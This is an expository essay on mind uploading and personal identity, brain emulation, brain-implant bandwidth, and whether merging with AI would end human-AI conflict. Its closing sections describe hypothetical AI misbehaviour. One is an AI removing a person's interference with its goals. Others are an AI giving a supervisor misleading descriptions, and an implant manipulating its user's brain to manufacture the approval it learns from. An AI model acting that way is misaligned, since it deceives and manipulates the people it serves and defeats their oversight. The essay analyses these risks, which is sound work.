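Moravec answered the second worry with a theory he named pattern identity. He argued that a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, and that the material carrying it doesn't matter: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." He compared a person to a sentence, which remains one sentence however many copies a printer makes.

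Kurzweil starts from the same idea. His cells and molecules come and go, so he compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. He exaggerates when he says that his particles are completely different from those of a month ago, since the DNA in most neurons of the cortex lasts a lifetime. But so much of the rest changes that a person's survival can't depend on keeping the same matter.

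Kurzweil's essay "Who am I" then argues against the theory. If someone copied him while he slept and told him in the morning that his old body was no longer needed, he would object, because he would still be there and might never have known that the copy existed. The copy is therefore not him, and destroying the original would be the end of him. Gradual replacement has the same result, a new Ray and no old one, so it should also be the end of him. Yet his body replaces its own molecules all the time, which raises the question of whether he is constantly turning into someone else. Kurzweil leaves that question open, and is more candid about the uncertainty here than in his forecasts of merger.

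Chalmers's example shows why copies are awkward for the pattern theory. A harmless scan of Dave on Monday leaves two conscious beings, BioDave in the clinic and DigiDave in a computer. If DigiDave is Dave, BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both are Dave, they must be identical to each other. But BioDave may have a headache that DigiDave lacks, so they can't be one person. If DigiDave is not Dave, and the clinic kills BioDave on Tuesday, nothing in the computer changes. It is hard to see how BioDave's death could turn DigiDave into Dave, or why Dave would be any more likely to survive if the clinic killed BioDave during the scan rather than a day later.

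Some philosophers accept that it would help. On their "closest continuer" theory, Dave survives as whoever is most closely related to him afterwards, which is BioDave if he lives and DigiDave if he doesn't. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to someone else. Moravec argued instead that both are Dave at first and become two people as their experiences diverge. On his view, killing either one immediately would lose almost nothing, but killing one after a year would be murder. He attributed any remaining fear of death in a person with a recent backup to an "evolutionary hangover". His view is a reasonable account of what the world loses, but BioDave would experience none of DigiDave's later life.

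Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers the optimists more help, although Parfit didn't discuss uploading. He imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of a brain into two bodies. If only one transplant worked, the patient would survive. If both worked, the patient couldn't be identical to two different people, but a second success could hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is not identity but the continuity of memory, character and intention, which a person can have with two successors at once. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply to the case of the two Daves. But it means that uploading promises Dave a successor who is related to him in the way that matters, rather than his own survival.

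Schneider doubts that a customer would settle for that. In an extract from her book *Artificial You* (2019), which Nautilus published as "You Won't Survive a Merger with AI", she discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumor, pays a company to move his mind into an android. When the scan ends, he is still in the tube and still ill. The android takes over his legal identity while he goes to a colony on the moon to die. Schneider concludes that having the same pattern is not enough to be the same person. Believers in the pattern theory could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. That would make Jake the man on the moon, but it would also mean that a mindscan cannot save anyone.

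A follower of Parfit would reply that she is still asking about identity. Her objection is also weaker against gradual replacement. She writes that the added condition would rule out any kind of uploading, but a brain replaced piece by piece inside one skull follows a continuous path.

### Is gradual replacement safer?

Chalmers argues that a person would survive having their brain gradually replaced by a machine. He imagines replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month for 100 months. After one month he is surely still Dave, and no later month seems different. If each month's Dave is the same person as the last, the wholly artificial Dave at the end is the original. Anyone who denies this has to identify the month in which Dave dies, and eventually the neuron whose replacement kills him, although people lose neurons every day and survive. The alternative is to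 say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave gradually ceases to survive.

This has the form of the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap, where steps too small to matter add up to a large change. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument. If Dave stays awake throughout, each moment of his consciousness leads into the next, forming a single stream, and a person whose stream continues has survived. But survival may not require an unbroken stream. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, rejects the claim that an upload must preserve one, and general anesthesia interrupts consciousness, yet nobody thinks the patient has died.

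Gradual replacement could be sped up from years to hours to seconds, until it became instant. If no particular speed makes it fatal, instant replacement is survivable too. In 2016, Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued on this basis that a person would survive both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy, or neither. Replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, and they saw no principled point between that pace and instant replacement at which survival would end. They then compared instant replacement with building an identical artificial brain elsewhere. The only difference they found was the distance between the original and the replacement, a few thousandths of a millimeter versus perhaps light-years, and again they saw no obvious place to draw a line.

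Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. A garage that replaces a car's worn parts as they fail returns the same car, but one that scraps every part overnight and assembles the same model from new parts returns a different car. Weber explains this by "immanent causation", meaning that a thing that lasts must be largely the cause of its own later states. Gradual replacement preserves a great deal of this causation and sudden replacement little or none, so a person could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second.

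Weber's distinction is real, but it is a matter of degree. A scanned copy also gets its state from the original brain, through a scanner, and each of Chalmers's tiny devices is in effect a scanner that works on one neuron at a time. Cars are also an uncertain guide, because whether a rebuilt car is "the same car" may be partly a choice of words, and few people would accept that about their own survival.

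Chalmers is reasonably confident about gradual uploading but would hesitate to undergo the destructive kind. Philosophers are also divided about teletransportation, which destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent thought the person dies.

Even a safe transfer may not preserve the person for long. Schneider warns that after too many enhancements, whoever remains "may not even be you". The warning also applies to Kurzweil's nanobots, even though they don't copy or remove anything. Chalmers answers that a person can survive a complete overhaul if it happens one component at a time and each stage is continuous with the last, much as a child survives becoming an adult. Moravec's predictions make this answer hard to rely on. He expected uploaded people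 to delay their boredom, enlarge their memories and trade skills and recollections until they remembered "mostly other people's experiences". He also compared a person to a sentence, which becomes a different sentence if it changes significantly.

Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) printed Schneider's warning in November beside a statement by Kurzweil, who now advises a brain-interface company called Subsense. "We expand how we think," he said. "That's the definition of humans." This may describe the species well, but it doesn't answer Schneider's question about the individual patient.

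### What researchers can map and simulate

The most thorough recent survey, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes a simulation, which gives the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. In its example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one. The example counts against another of Moravec's suggestions, in which a person wears a computer for years until it can impersonate them, and it takes over their life when they die.

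The largest complete maps of adult brains are still those of flies. Rivera (2024) reported the first of these connectomes, or full wiring diagrams, in *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome*. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *See a map of the male fruit fly brain*. The map, made by Google, the Janelia research campus and their partners, covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 500,000 times as many. Researchers have mapped only pieces of mammal brains, such as the cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex that the MICrONS consortium published in 2025, with some 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses.

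Simulations have gone further than maps because programmers can fill the gaps with assumptions. Models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known behavior of some of its circuits. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with about 10 million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built it from data on typical cells and connections, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. Engineers also used the new fly map to build a model that plays the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project* explains that people train these simulated brains to play, so their scores are weak evidence of what the original fly would have done.

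Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to a human emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large clusters of graphics chips have run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain, with memory and the connections between chips as the bottlenecks. The data are much further behind:

- **Wiring.** Mapping costs have fallen from about $16,500 a neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 for larval zebrafish. At $100 each, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. People still have to correct the software's mistakes.
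- **Molecules.** Electron microscopes show where neurons connect but reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly they respond. A technique that physically expands the tissue and labels its proteins may help.
- **Activity.** No method has yet recorded every spike from over 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. The best recordings in mice reach about a million cortical neurons, without resolving single spikes.
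- **Relevance.** Nobody knows which details an emulation needs. Hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the rules by which connections change could all matter.

The last gap is also a problem for Chalmers's argument, which assumes that each chip does everything its neuron did. Until researchers know what a neuron contributes, they can't know whether a chip meets that condition. A wiring diagram can leave out a lot. Biologists published one for a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and models today reproduce only some of the worm's behaviors.

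Connectome research is attracting more money. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) covers Davi Bock's project to make the technology available across biology. Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome. But these methods require a dead brain, which technicians fix with chemicals and cut into sections tens of nanometers thick, so the research leads towards scan-and-copy, the route with the weakest case for survival. To support gradual replacement, Kurzweil could cite a San Diego experiment in which electronic neurons joined a network of spiny lobster neurons and the hybrid settled into the network's usual pattern. Nobody has yet replaced a working region of a human brain this way.

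## Could enhanced humans keep pace with machine intelligence?

Uploading is a long way off, so people who want to keep up with AI mostly hope to do it by connecting a living brain to a computer. The best known of them is Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. He thinks people are already cyborgs of a sort, since their phones and laptops work as an extra layer of the mind, but he considers the connection between that layer and the brain too slow.

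### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk measures the connection in bits per second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he reasoned that a person's average output is below one bit a second because nobody produces 86,400 words or word fragments in a day, which has 86,400 seconds. This counts a word as one bit, which is too low, but the conclusion is about right. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day, at roughly five bits a word, averages 0.9 bits a second.

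An AI could communicate at trillions of bits a second. Musk said that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for a person to finish a sentence, and that it would be "like talking to a tree". He also considers speech wasteful, because the speaker has to compress an idea into a few syllables and hope that the listener reconstructs the same idea, though he conceded that this compression helps people find out what matters in the idea. He expected more electrodes and better signal processing to bring implants to 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million by about 2029.

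For this plan to work, the brain must produce thoughts much faster than the mouth and hands can deliver them.

### Ten bits a second

Two Caltech neuroscientists, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of how much information people handle per second in many kinds of task. They counted only differences that affect the result, so a typist who hits the right key a little harder conveys nothing extra. An expert types 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second, and a word has about 5 characters. English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit, which gives

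2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

A Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, which Zimmer (2024) described in The New York Times, found that they typed an average of 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Playing the video game *StarCraft* professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
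| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards (world record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The figures of 39 bits a second for speaking and 13 for listening measure different things. Speech carries about 39 bits a second in its sounds and about 13 in its words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). Musk's figure of a million bits a second is at least 20,000 times higher than any rate in the table.

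The Rubik's cube result counts against one reply Musk could make, that fingers and tongues cause the slowness and an implant would bypass them. A blindfolded solver studies the cube for a few seconds, when fast fingers are little help, before starting to turn it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements and the record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, so he took in 65/5.5 = 11.8 bits a second. He needed only slightly longer to make the moves. If his hands had been the bottleneck, he should have spent far longer moving than looking.

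Zheng and Meister call the belief in a much faster inner life "the Musk illusion". Because a person could think any one of a thousand things in the next second, all thousand seem to be present at once, but they can only come one after another. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, which is slow enough that he could just use a telephone.

Ten bits a second is not a proven limit. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and following an AI's reasoning is a conscious task. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that every measurement so far has gone through a natural body, so a faster stream of plans or meanings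 might still exist inside the brain. Nobody has found such a stream, and it would have to be enormous for Musk's forecast to come true.

More electrodes can be useful even if thought is slow. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for Neuralink's rival Paradromics, Angle compares an implant to a police speed camera. The camera needs a sharp picture to read a license plate, though the plate number takes only a few bytes to send. Similarly, an implant may have to record a lot of brain activity to identify the word a person wants. Extra electrodes make that reading more accurate, but they don't make the person choose words faster.

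Jiang explains that reading more of the brain also makes it harder to tell which words a person means to say. A word may be active in the language areas because the person is about to say it, is reading it silently, or has just decided against it. The person has to confirm which words they mean, and can only do so at human speed. Software that predicts the next word can reduce the number of choices, as it does on a phone, but then the machine supplies more of the message.

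An implant that writes to the brain couldn't make someone a pianist by copying another pianist's brain activity, because a pianist's skill depends on the player's own hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang thinks stimulation may speed up practice, and leaves open whether an implant could write facts into memory.

### Bostrom's objections to brain interfaces

Bostrom rejected BCIs as a likely path to superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), two years before Neuralink existed. He began with the medical risks, which include infection, bleeding, electrodes that shift and cognitive decline. In one study he cited, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on verbal fluency, selective attention and verbal memory. Someone with a severe illness may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy volunteer would want a very large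 benefit to justify them.

Bostrom doubted that implants would help healthy people take in information much faster, because their eyes already do this quickly. The retina sends nearly 10 million bits a second to the brain, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. A person at a screen therefore gets most of what an implant could provide, without surgery. This is a strong objection to implants that bring information in, but Musk complains mainly about how slowly people get information out. To answer that complaint, Bostrom needs something like the estimate that human thought runs at about 10 bits a second.

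His most important objection was that the brain itself is the bottleneck. More data would do little for thinking or learning unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it improved too. Those parts make up almost the whole brain, so a real upgrade would require a "whole brain prosthesis", which he called another name for artificial general intelligence. Anyone who had built one could run it outside the body, without surgery. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to these chapters, he thinks most paths to superintelligence, including biological ones, probably end in machine superintelligence.

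A defender of BCIs can reply that nobody has to upgrade the whole brain at once, because a hybrid can combine the strengths of human and machine. For some years, a competent chess player with a laptop could beat both grandmasters and the strongest programs playing alone. The programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. The hybrid had an advantage only while the human had knowledge of chess that the program lacked.

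### The shrinking biological share

Kurzweil's own figures show how small the brain's part in a hybrid would become. He put one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and rounded the number of people up to 10¹⁰, so all human brains together manage 10²⁶. He treats that total as fixed and expects machine computation to double every year. If the two are equal in year zero, the biological share of all thinking after *n* years is

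1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

This share falls to 1/1,025, or about 0.1 per cent, after ten years and to 1/1,048,577, or about one millionth, after twenty. Slower growth only postpones the decline. If machine computation doubles every 16 months, as the price-performance figures in Kurzweil's 2024 book imply, the share falls to a millionth after 27 years instead of 20. Doubling the number of people would delay the decline by only one doubling period.

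None of this bothers Kurzweil, because he counts the machine part of a mind as part of the person. But then only the machine part is keeping pace, and it would do so just as well without the brain.

A tiny share of the calculations need not mean a tiny share of the influence. A driver supplies almost none of a car's power and still decides where it goes. The trouble starts when a fast machine has to wait for a slow brain. Computer designers use a formula for such cases, Amdahl's law. Let *f* be the fraction of a task's original time that must still pass through a brain at its present speed, and suppose machines do everything else *s* times faster. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

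1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

If *f* is 1 per cent, this can never exceed 100, however large *s* becomes. For example, a project might take people 100 hours, one of which needs human judgement. If machines work a thousand times faster than people, they finish the other 99 hours' work in 6 minutes, and the project takes 66 minutes. An AI that did everything itself would need only 6 minutes. If machines work a million times faster, the joint project still takes an hour, while the AI alone finishes in about a third of a second.

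A better interface would shorten only the time the person spends typing and reading in that hour. If that is half the hour, a perfect interface raises the limit from 100 to 200, because the half hour of thinking remains. People could also hand over more of the judgement. If they kept only 0.1 per cent of the work, the limit would rise to 1,000, but they would be taking less part in it.

A thousand people could judge a thousand projects at once, which would increase the total work done but wouldn't finish any single project sooner. The speed of each project matters when one side is racing or fighting an AI that doesn't wait for people.

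### What implants can do in 2026

Nearly everything brain implants do today restores an ability lost to illness or injury. In 2023, as part of an academic trial called BrainGate2, a surgeon at UC Davis placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and communicated almost 2 million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. In other academic work, two paralyzed people typed by trying to move their fingers while an AI model inferred which keys they meant. The faster typist reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

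Neuralink has many more patients but has published less about them. Its device has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads, which a robot sews into the motor cortex. Vance's *The Merge* describes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic who received his implant in January 2024 and uses it to move a cursor. Later that year, Musk said only 10 to 15 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes were working. In the second patient the figure was 39 per cent, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

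By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* confirms that seven of them had surgery at the center's London hospital in the last three months of 2025. The company reported a typing speed of 40 words a minute. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) also relays its claim that several participants had controlled a cursor faster than the 8 to 10 bits a second that able-bodied people manage with a mouse. One passed 10 bits a second within his first week.

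In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study that supports an application to sell a device. By its own count, Neuralink then had more than 30 participants. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant. In another Neuralink trial, VOICE, the implant turns imagined speech into sound, but Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data are still to come. On December 1, a commentator, The Drey Dossier, complained that Neuralink had not produced the peer-reviewed paper on its human results that it had promised in 2025. The cursor speeds are therefore figures reported by Neuralink itself.

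Converting these typing and speech rates to bits by Zheng and Meister's method allows a comparison with people who have no implant.

| | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Academic typing implant, faster user | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| UC Davis speech implant | 56 | 4.7 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable speech | 160 | 13 |

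Harrell's implant has a quarter as many electrodes as Neuralink's but produces words faster. The comparison is imperfect because decoding speech differs from decoding hand movements, but it fits Jiang's view that electrode counts are a poor guide to how fast a person can communicate. Even Neuralink's best cursor speed is about 1/100,000 of the rate Musk thought possible by 2029.

Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its device through a vein until it lies next to the motor cortex, but the device has only 16 electrodes and picks up much less detail. In its US trial, six people lived with the device for a year without a death or lasting disability from it. Blackwell (2026), in *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them*, makes the stronger claim that there were zero safety events. Six patients are too few to establish much. Even if each recipient had a 39 per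 cent chance of a serious complication, a group of six would have none about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

The highest data rate reported for a brain implant is Paradromics' figure of more than 200 bits per second, over 20 times Neuralink's first results (Paradromics, *Think Fast*). The company designed the benchmark, which measures how much information the device can carry, and no person has communicated at that speed. The device's recordings over four years come from sheep (BCI, Decoded, 2026, *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts*).

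Ultrasound might one day read the brain without surgery. In June 2026, the start-up Aleph published a three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, made through the intact skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) describes infusing tiny gas bubbles into the blood for four minutes and using software to pinpoint the center of each bubble as it drifts through the vessels. Aleph wants to do without the bubbles and follow changes in blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. It hopes to record a million points across the brain, and estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. So far, though, it has imaged only the vessels, not brain activity. Blood flow also lags behind the neurons by seconds, so the method would cover a wide area of the brain but track activity slowly.

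Published evidence on safety is thin for every kind of implant. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed this evidence in October and found reports of neurological and wound complications around surgery, side effects of stimulation and changes in the devices. When an implant fails, patients can also lose an ability they have come to depend on. The patient groups studied are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term monitoring is incomplete. Tu advises against treating any type of implant as generally safe.

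### Patients and healthy people

Communicating at 56 words a minute lets Harrell have conversations that would otherwise be impossible. A healthy person can already type nearly that fast, or talk almost three times as fast, and would gain nothing from the same operation. Of the results here, only Neuralink's cursor speeds exceed what healthy people can do, and only by a small margin.

Patients may want a fast interface for reasons other than speed. Zheng and Meister suggest that a blind person could have a computer describe the scene in words, since people take in no more than about 10 bits a second from it. Angle agrees that this is probably more useful than a crude implant, but says it would be little consolation to someone who wants to see their children's faces. Implants are also improving. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that every patient with an older retinal implant was still legally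 blind. BCI, Decoded reports that 38 people received a newer implant, PRIMA, and that 14 of the 18 tested after three years could read at least 15 more letters on an eye chart. These figures come from the company and leave out the other 20 patients, but they show that restoring some sight is possible.

Musk accepts that medical uses have to come first. He said that thousands of people should have used implants for years at minimal risk before anyone considers augmenting healthy users. But he would give patients abilities beyond the normal as soon as possible, since the surgeon is "in there" anyway. In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, Anders Sandberg points out that replacing an implant would be harder than replacing a phone, because he would have to go to a hospital and have something taken out of his brain instead of going to a shop.

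Manufacturing would also take time. In The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push for High Volume*, Carolina Aguilar, who runs the rival company INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, interprets Musk's "high-volume" production as hundreds of implants a year, rising to low thousands and eventually perhaps tens of thousands. At 50,000 a year, reaching one American in a hundred would take almost 70 years.

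### Genes and fast uploads

Parents could instead have more intelligent children. In embryo selection, a couple using IVF picks the embryo whose genes predict the highest intelligence. If the genetic potential of a couple's embryos varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. That is a gain of about 11.5 points, the same figure as in Bostrom's book. This assumes perfect prediction. If a genetic test captures only a tenth of the variation, the gain is multiplied by √0.1, which reduces it to under 4 points.

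Laboratories might go further by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, using them to make new embryos and selecting again, which would fit several generations into a few years. The gains could be far larger, and a generation of exceptionally able scientists might do much to make AI safe. But nobody has carried out this cycle in humans, and the children would still have to grow up. A child conceived in 2027 would start a research career around 2050, five years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. More intelligent people could design still more intelligent people, as in Good's intelligence explosion, but each round would take about 25 years and would not make their neurons any faster.

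A fast upload is the only form of enhancement that would escape the limit in Amdahl's law, because the mind would run on hardware that engineers can speed up. At a thousand times normal speed, an uploaded person could do an hour's thinking in under four seconds. The obstacle is how long uploading would take to develop. Between the worm map of 1986 and the fly map of 2026, the number of neurons in the largest complete wiring map doubled about every 4.4 years. Mapping a human brain would take 19 more doublings, which would finish around 2110 at the old pace, or in 2045 if the number doubled every year. A working emulation needs much more than a map. Even with a working emulation, AI developers could redesign their systems freely, while an upload would have to keep the structure of one particular brain or risk becoming someone else.

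### Would it be enough to supervise?

People may not need to keep pace. A company's owners, for example, don't have to be cleverer than its engineers. Musk suggested that humans could serve as AI's "source of will". He said the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, spends most of its time trying to satisfy the limbic system, an older and much less intelligent part behind appetites and emotions. AI might work for people in the same way.

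The 10-bit estimate supports this idea. Zheng and Meister note that a paralyzed person could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few words if the robot predicted the most likely requests. At 10 bits per second, a person without an implant could choose among 1,024 options every second, which over an eight-hour day is equivalent to answering 288,000 yes-or-no questions. But Angle argues that letting an AI copilot take over most of a movement takes agency away from the user, and that nobody who can move would accept this permanently.

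Checking an AI's work is much harder than giving it orders. If an AI draws up the 1,024 options and describes what each would do, a supervisor who can't follow its reasoning has to rely on the descriptions. In mathematics, a simple program can check a formal proof line by line, so the person only has to understand the theorem. Business plans and military strategies can't be checked this way. A much slower supervisor can therefore still oversee an AI if it is honest, or if trustworthy tools can detect when it isn't. Without either, a faster connection to the AI would mostly give the supervisor misleading descriptions sooner.

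AI could also enhance the human supervisors by speeding up neurotechnology. It already turns brain signals into letters and speech. The usual processing keeps only 0.1 per cent of what an ultrasound probe receives, and Aleph hopes machine learning will recover some of the information now discarded. Faster design is a real possibility, and it weakens any forecast that assumes implants will keep improving at their past pace.

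Amdahl's law applies to this research as well. Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to implant its first patient and almost three more to get permission for a pivotal trial. If a better implant would normally take ten years, including four spent monitoring patients, infinitely fast research would still leave those four years, a speedup of only 2.5 times. Regulators could accept a shorter wait, but a fault that appears only in the third year after surgery can't be observed sooner. An AI able to design an interface that lets people keep up with it would already be well ahead of them. They would have to trust its design before they had gained any of the ability they wanted for checking its work.

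## Would merging end the conflict between humans and AI?

Keeping pace with AI matters most if people and AI are on opposite sides. Kurzweil expected merger to leave only one side. Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. A conflict needs two parties with different aims.
2. Merger turns humans and AI into one party.
3. So after merger, humans and AI have no conflict.

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a well-known recent version of the argument in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He wrote that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". The two species in his example want the same thing and clash because only one can have it. The first premise should therefore be amended slightly to say that a conflict needs two parties whose aims can't both succeed. With that change the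 first premise holds, and the argument depends on the second.

Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that there would be no "clear distinction between human and machine". He asked how a human brain enlarged a trillionfold by implants would differ from a computer designed from brain scans and then enlarged a trillionfold. They might differ very little, but similar minds can still have conflicting interests, as when identical twins go to court over an inheritance. For merger to leave no separate sides, it would have to include every person and every powerful AI and align all their aims, including those of a person and the machine in that person's own head.

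### People who don't merge

Kurzweil promised people who refuse that superhuman minds would be their "transcendent servants", out of reverence and because it would cost so little.

There is a good argument that superintelligent minds would need only a tiny share of their resources to provide for unenhanced humans. Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times as powerful as human intelligence by the end of the century. If serving everybody took as much thinking as all human brains can do together, it would use about one part in 10²⁴ of the total. The Earth also receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so minds that could build elsewhere would lose little by leaving the whole planet to unenhanced humans.

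But even when protecting others would be easy, someone has to want to do it. People could protect every wild gorilla for a tiny share of their income, and few people have anything against gorillas. Both gorilla species are still critically endangered, because some people hunt them and others want their forests.

If reverence failed to protect unenhanced humans, the law might fail too. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) doubted that property rights would hold between groups with very unequal power. The stronger group could get governments to pass laws in its favor without staging a coup. Property rights also don't cover what nobody owns yet, which includes nearly all of space. Unenhanced humans could therefore keep everything they have and still end up with a vanishing share of the world's wealth. Moravec took this kind of danger seriously enough to want enhanced people exiled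 from Earth.

Refusing to merge could also become too expensive. *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay in favor of merger, compares AI to writing, which changed how people think. Its author hopes that people will be able to opt out for medical, family or religious reasons, but isn't sure that they can, and doubts that markets alone would allow it. If nobody could earn a living without an implant, nearly everyone might merge, many of them under pressure, and Kurzweil's single party would be closer to reality.

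### Merged people against each other

Eight billion people who each merged with a machine would remain separate people, and they could still fight over land, money or religion, as they do now. Kurzweil concedes this. He imagined a government, an extremist group or one clever individual slipping nanobots into a population's water or food, and he admitted there often seems to be a "lack of consensus" on what human values are.

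An optimist can accept all of this, because the argument was only that merging would end conflict between humans and AI. A war between merged people would at least have people on both sides, and the winners would presumably care about some of the things people care about now. That is better than nothing, but it falls well short of the single team Altman described. Both sides would also have far better weapons than armies have today.

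A commenter on *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a survey of the arguments by niplav on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggested wiring human brains together so that people could become superintelligent collectively. A complete version of this would leave only one party, but it would abolish the separate people whom merger was supposed to protect, and nobody would remain outside the group to notice its mistakes.

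### Who is in charge inside a merged mind?

Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, was somewhat comforted by the idea that an AI that was part of us would have motives tied to ours. But Strad also asked whether being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone control of it.

Niplav argues that merging wouldn't end the conflict. Most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction between a person and a computer, which doesn't change the goals of either. If an AI has a goal that the person doesn't share, and the person can interfere, the AI can pursue its goal better by removing the interference. Musk's comparison with the cortex and the limbic system doesn't help much, because those parts of the brain evolved together and neither can survive without the other. A company trains an AI separately from the person, and the AI can run without them.

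Engineers could try to build the machine part with no goals of its own, like a calculator. Niplav also describes several ways to divide the work, in which the person could rate the outcomes the AI proposes, do the long-term planning, or overrule the AI's decisions. Any of these might work if the AI did not interfere with the person's role. But if people could trust an AI enough to merge with it, they could also trust it as a separate machine, so its safety would come from how engineers built it and merging would not make it safer.

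A woman might have an implant that recommends actions and learns from her approval, which it reads from her brain. At first it is a tool. When she wants to visit her sister, the implant finds her a train. She chose the destination, she can check the timetable, and she would lose only a few minutes if she switched the implant off.

The implant becomes a partner when it starts to suggest goals too. It points out that she is happier in months when she sees her sister, and proposes regular visits. She can follow the reasoning and knows things the implant doesn't, for instance that her sister has a new baby and wants some peace. The implant revises the plan when she corrects it, and it corrects some of her mistakes too.

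The implant's recommendations govern her once she can't tell which are good. It now advises her to change jobs or to stop calling a friend, for reasons too complicated for her to follow. She approves because its past advice worked out well. She may feel just as free as she did when she was choosing trains.

Her approval rate would barely reveal the change. Suppose she gets 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 20 are bad for her, and she approves all the good ones. If she rejects 18 of the bad ones, her approval rate is 98.2 per cent and two bad ones get through. If she rejects only one, the rate is 99.9 per cent and 19 get through. To find out how many she was missing, somebody would have to slip known bad advice into the list and count how much of it she rejected. With a superhuman adviser, the testers might not know which advice is bad either.

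Learning from approval makes the problem worse. Suppose one recommendation would do her a lot of good and has a 70 per cent chance of approval, while another would do her little good and has a 90 per cent chance. An implant that learns only from approval will learn to offer the second. If it can also write to her brain, it can produce the approval it learns from. Kurzweil expected nanobots to be able to trigger emotions, so an implant made of them could attach a pleasant feeling to whatever it recommended.

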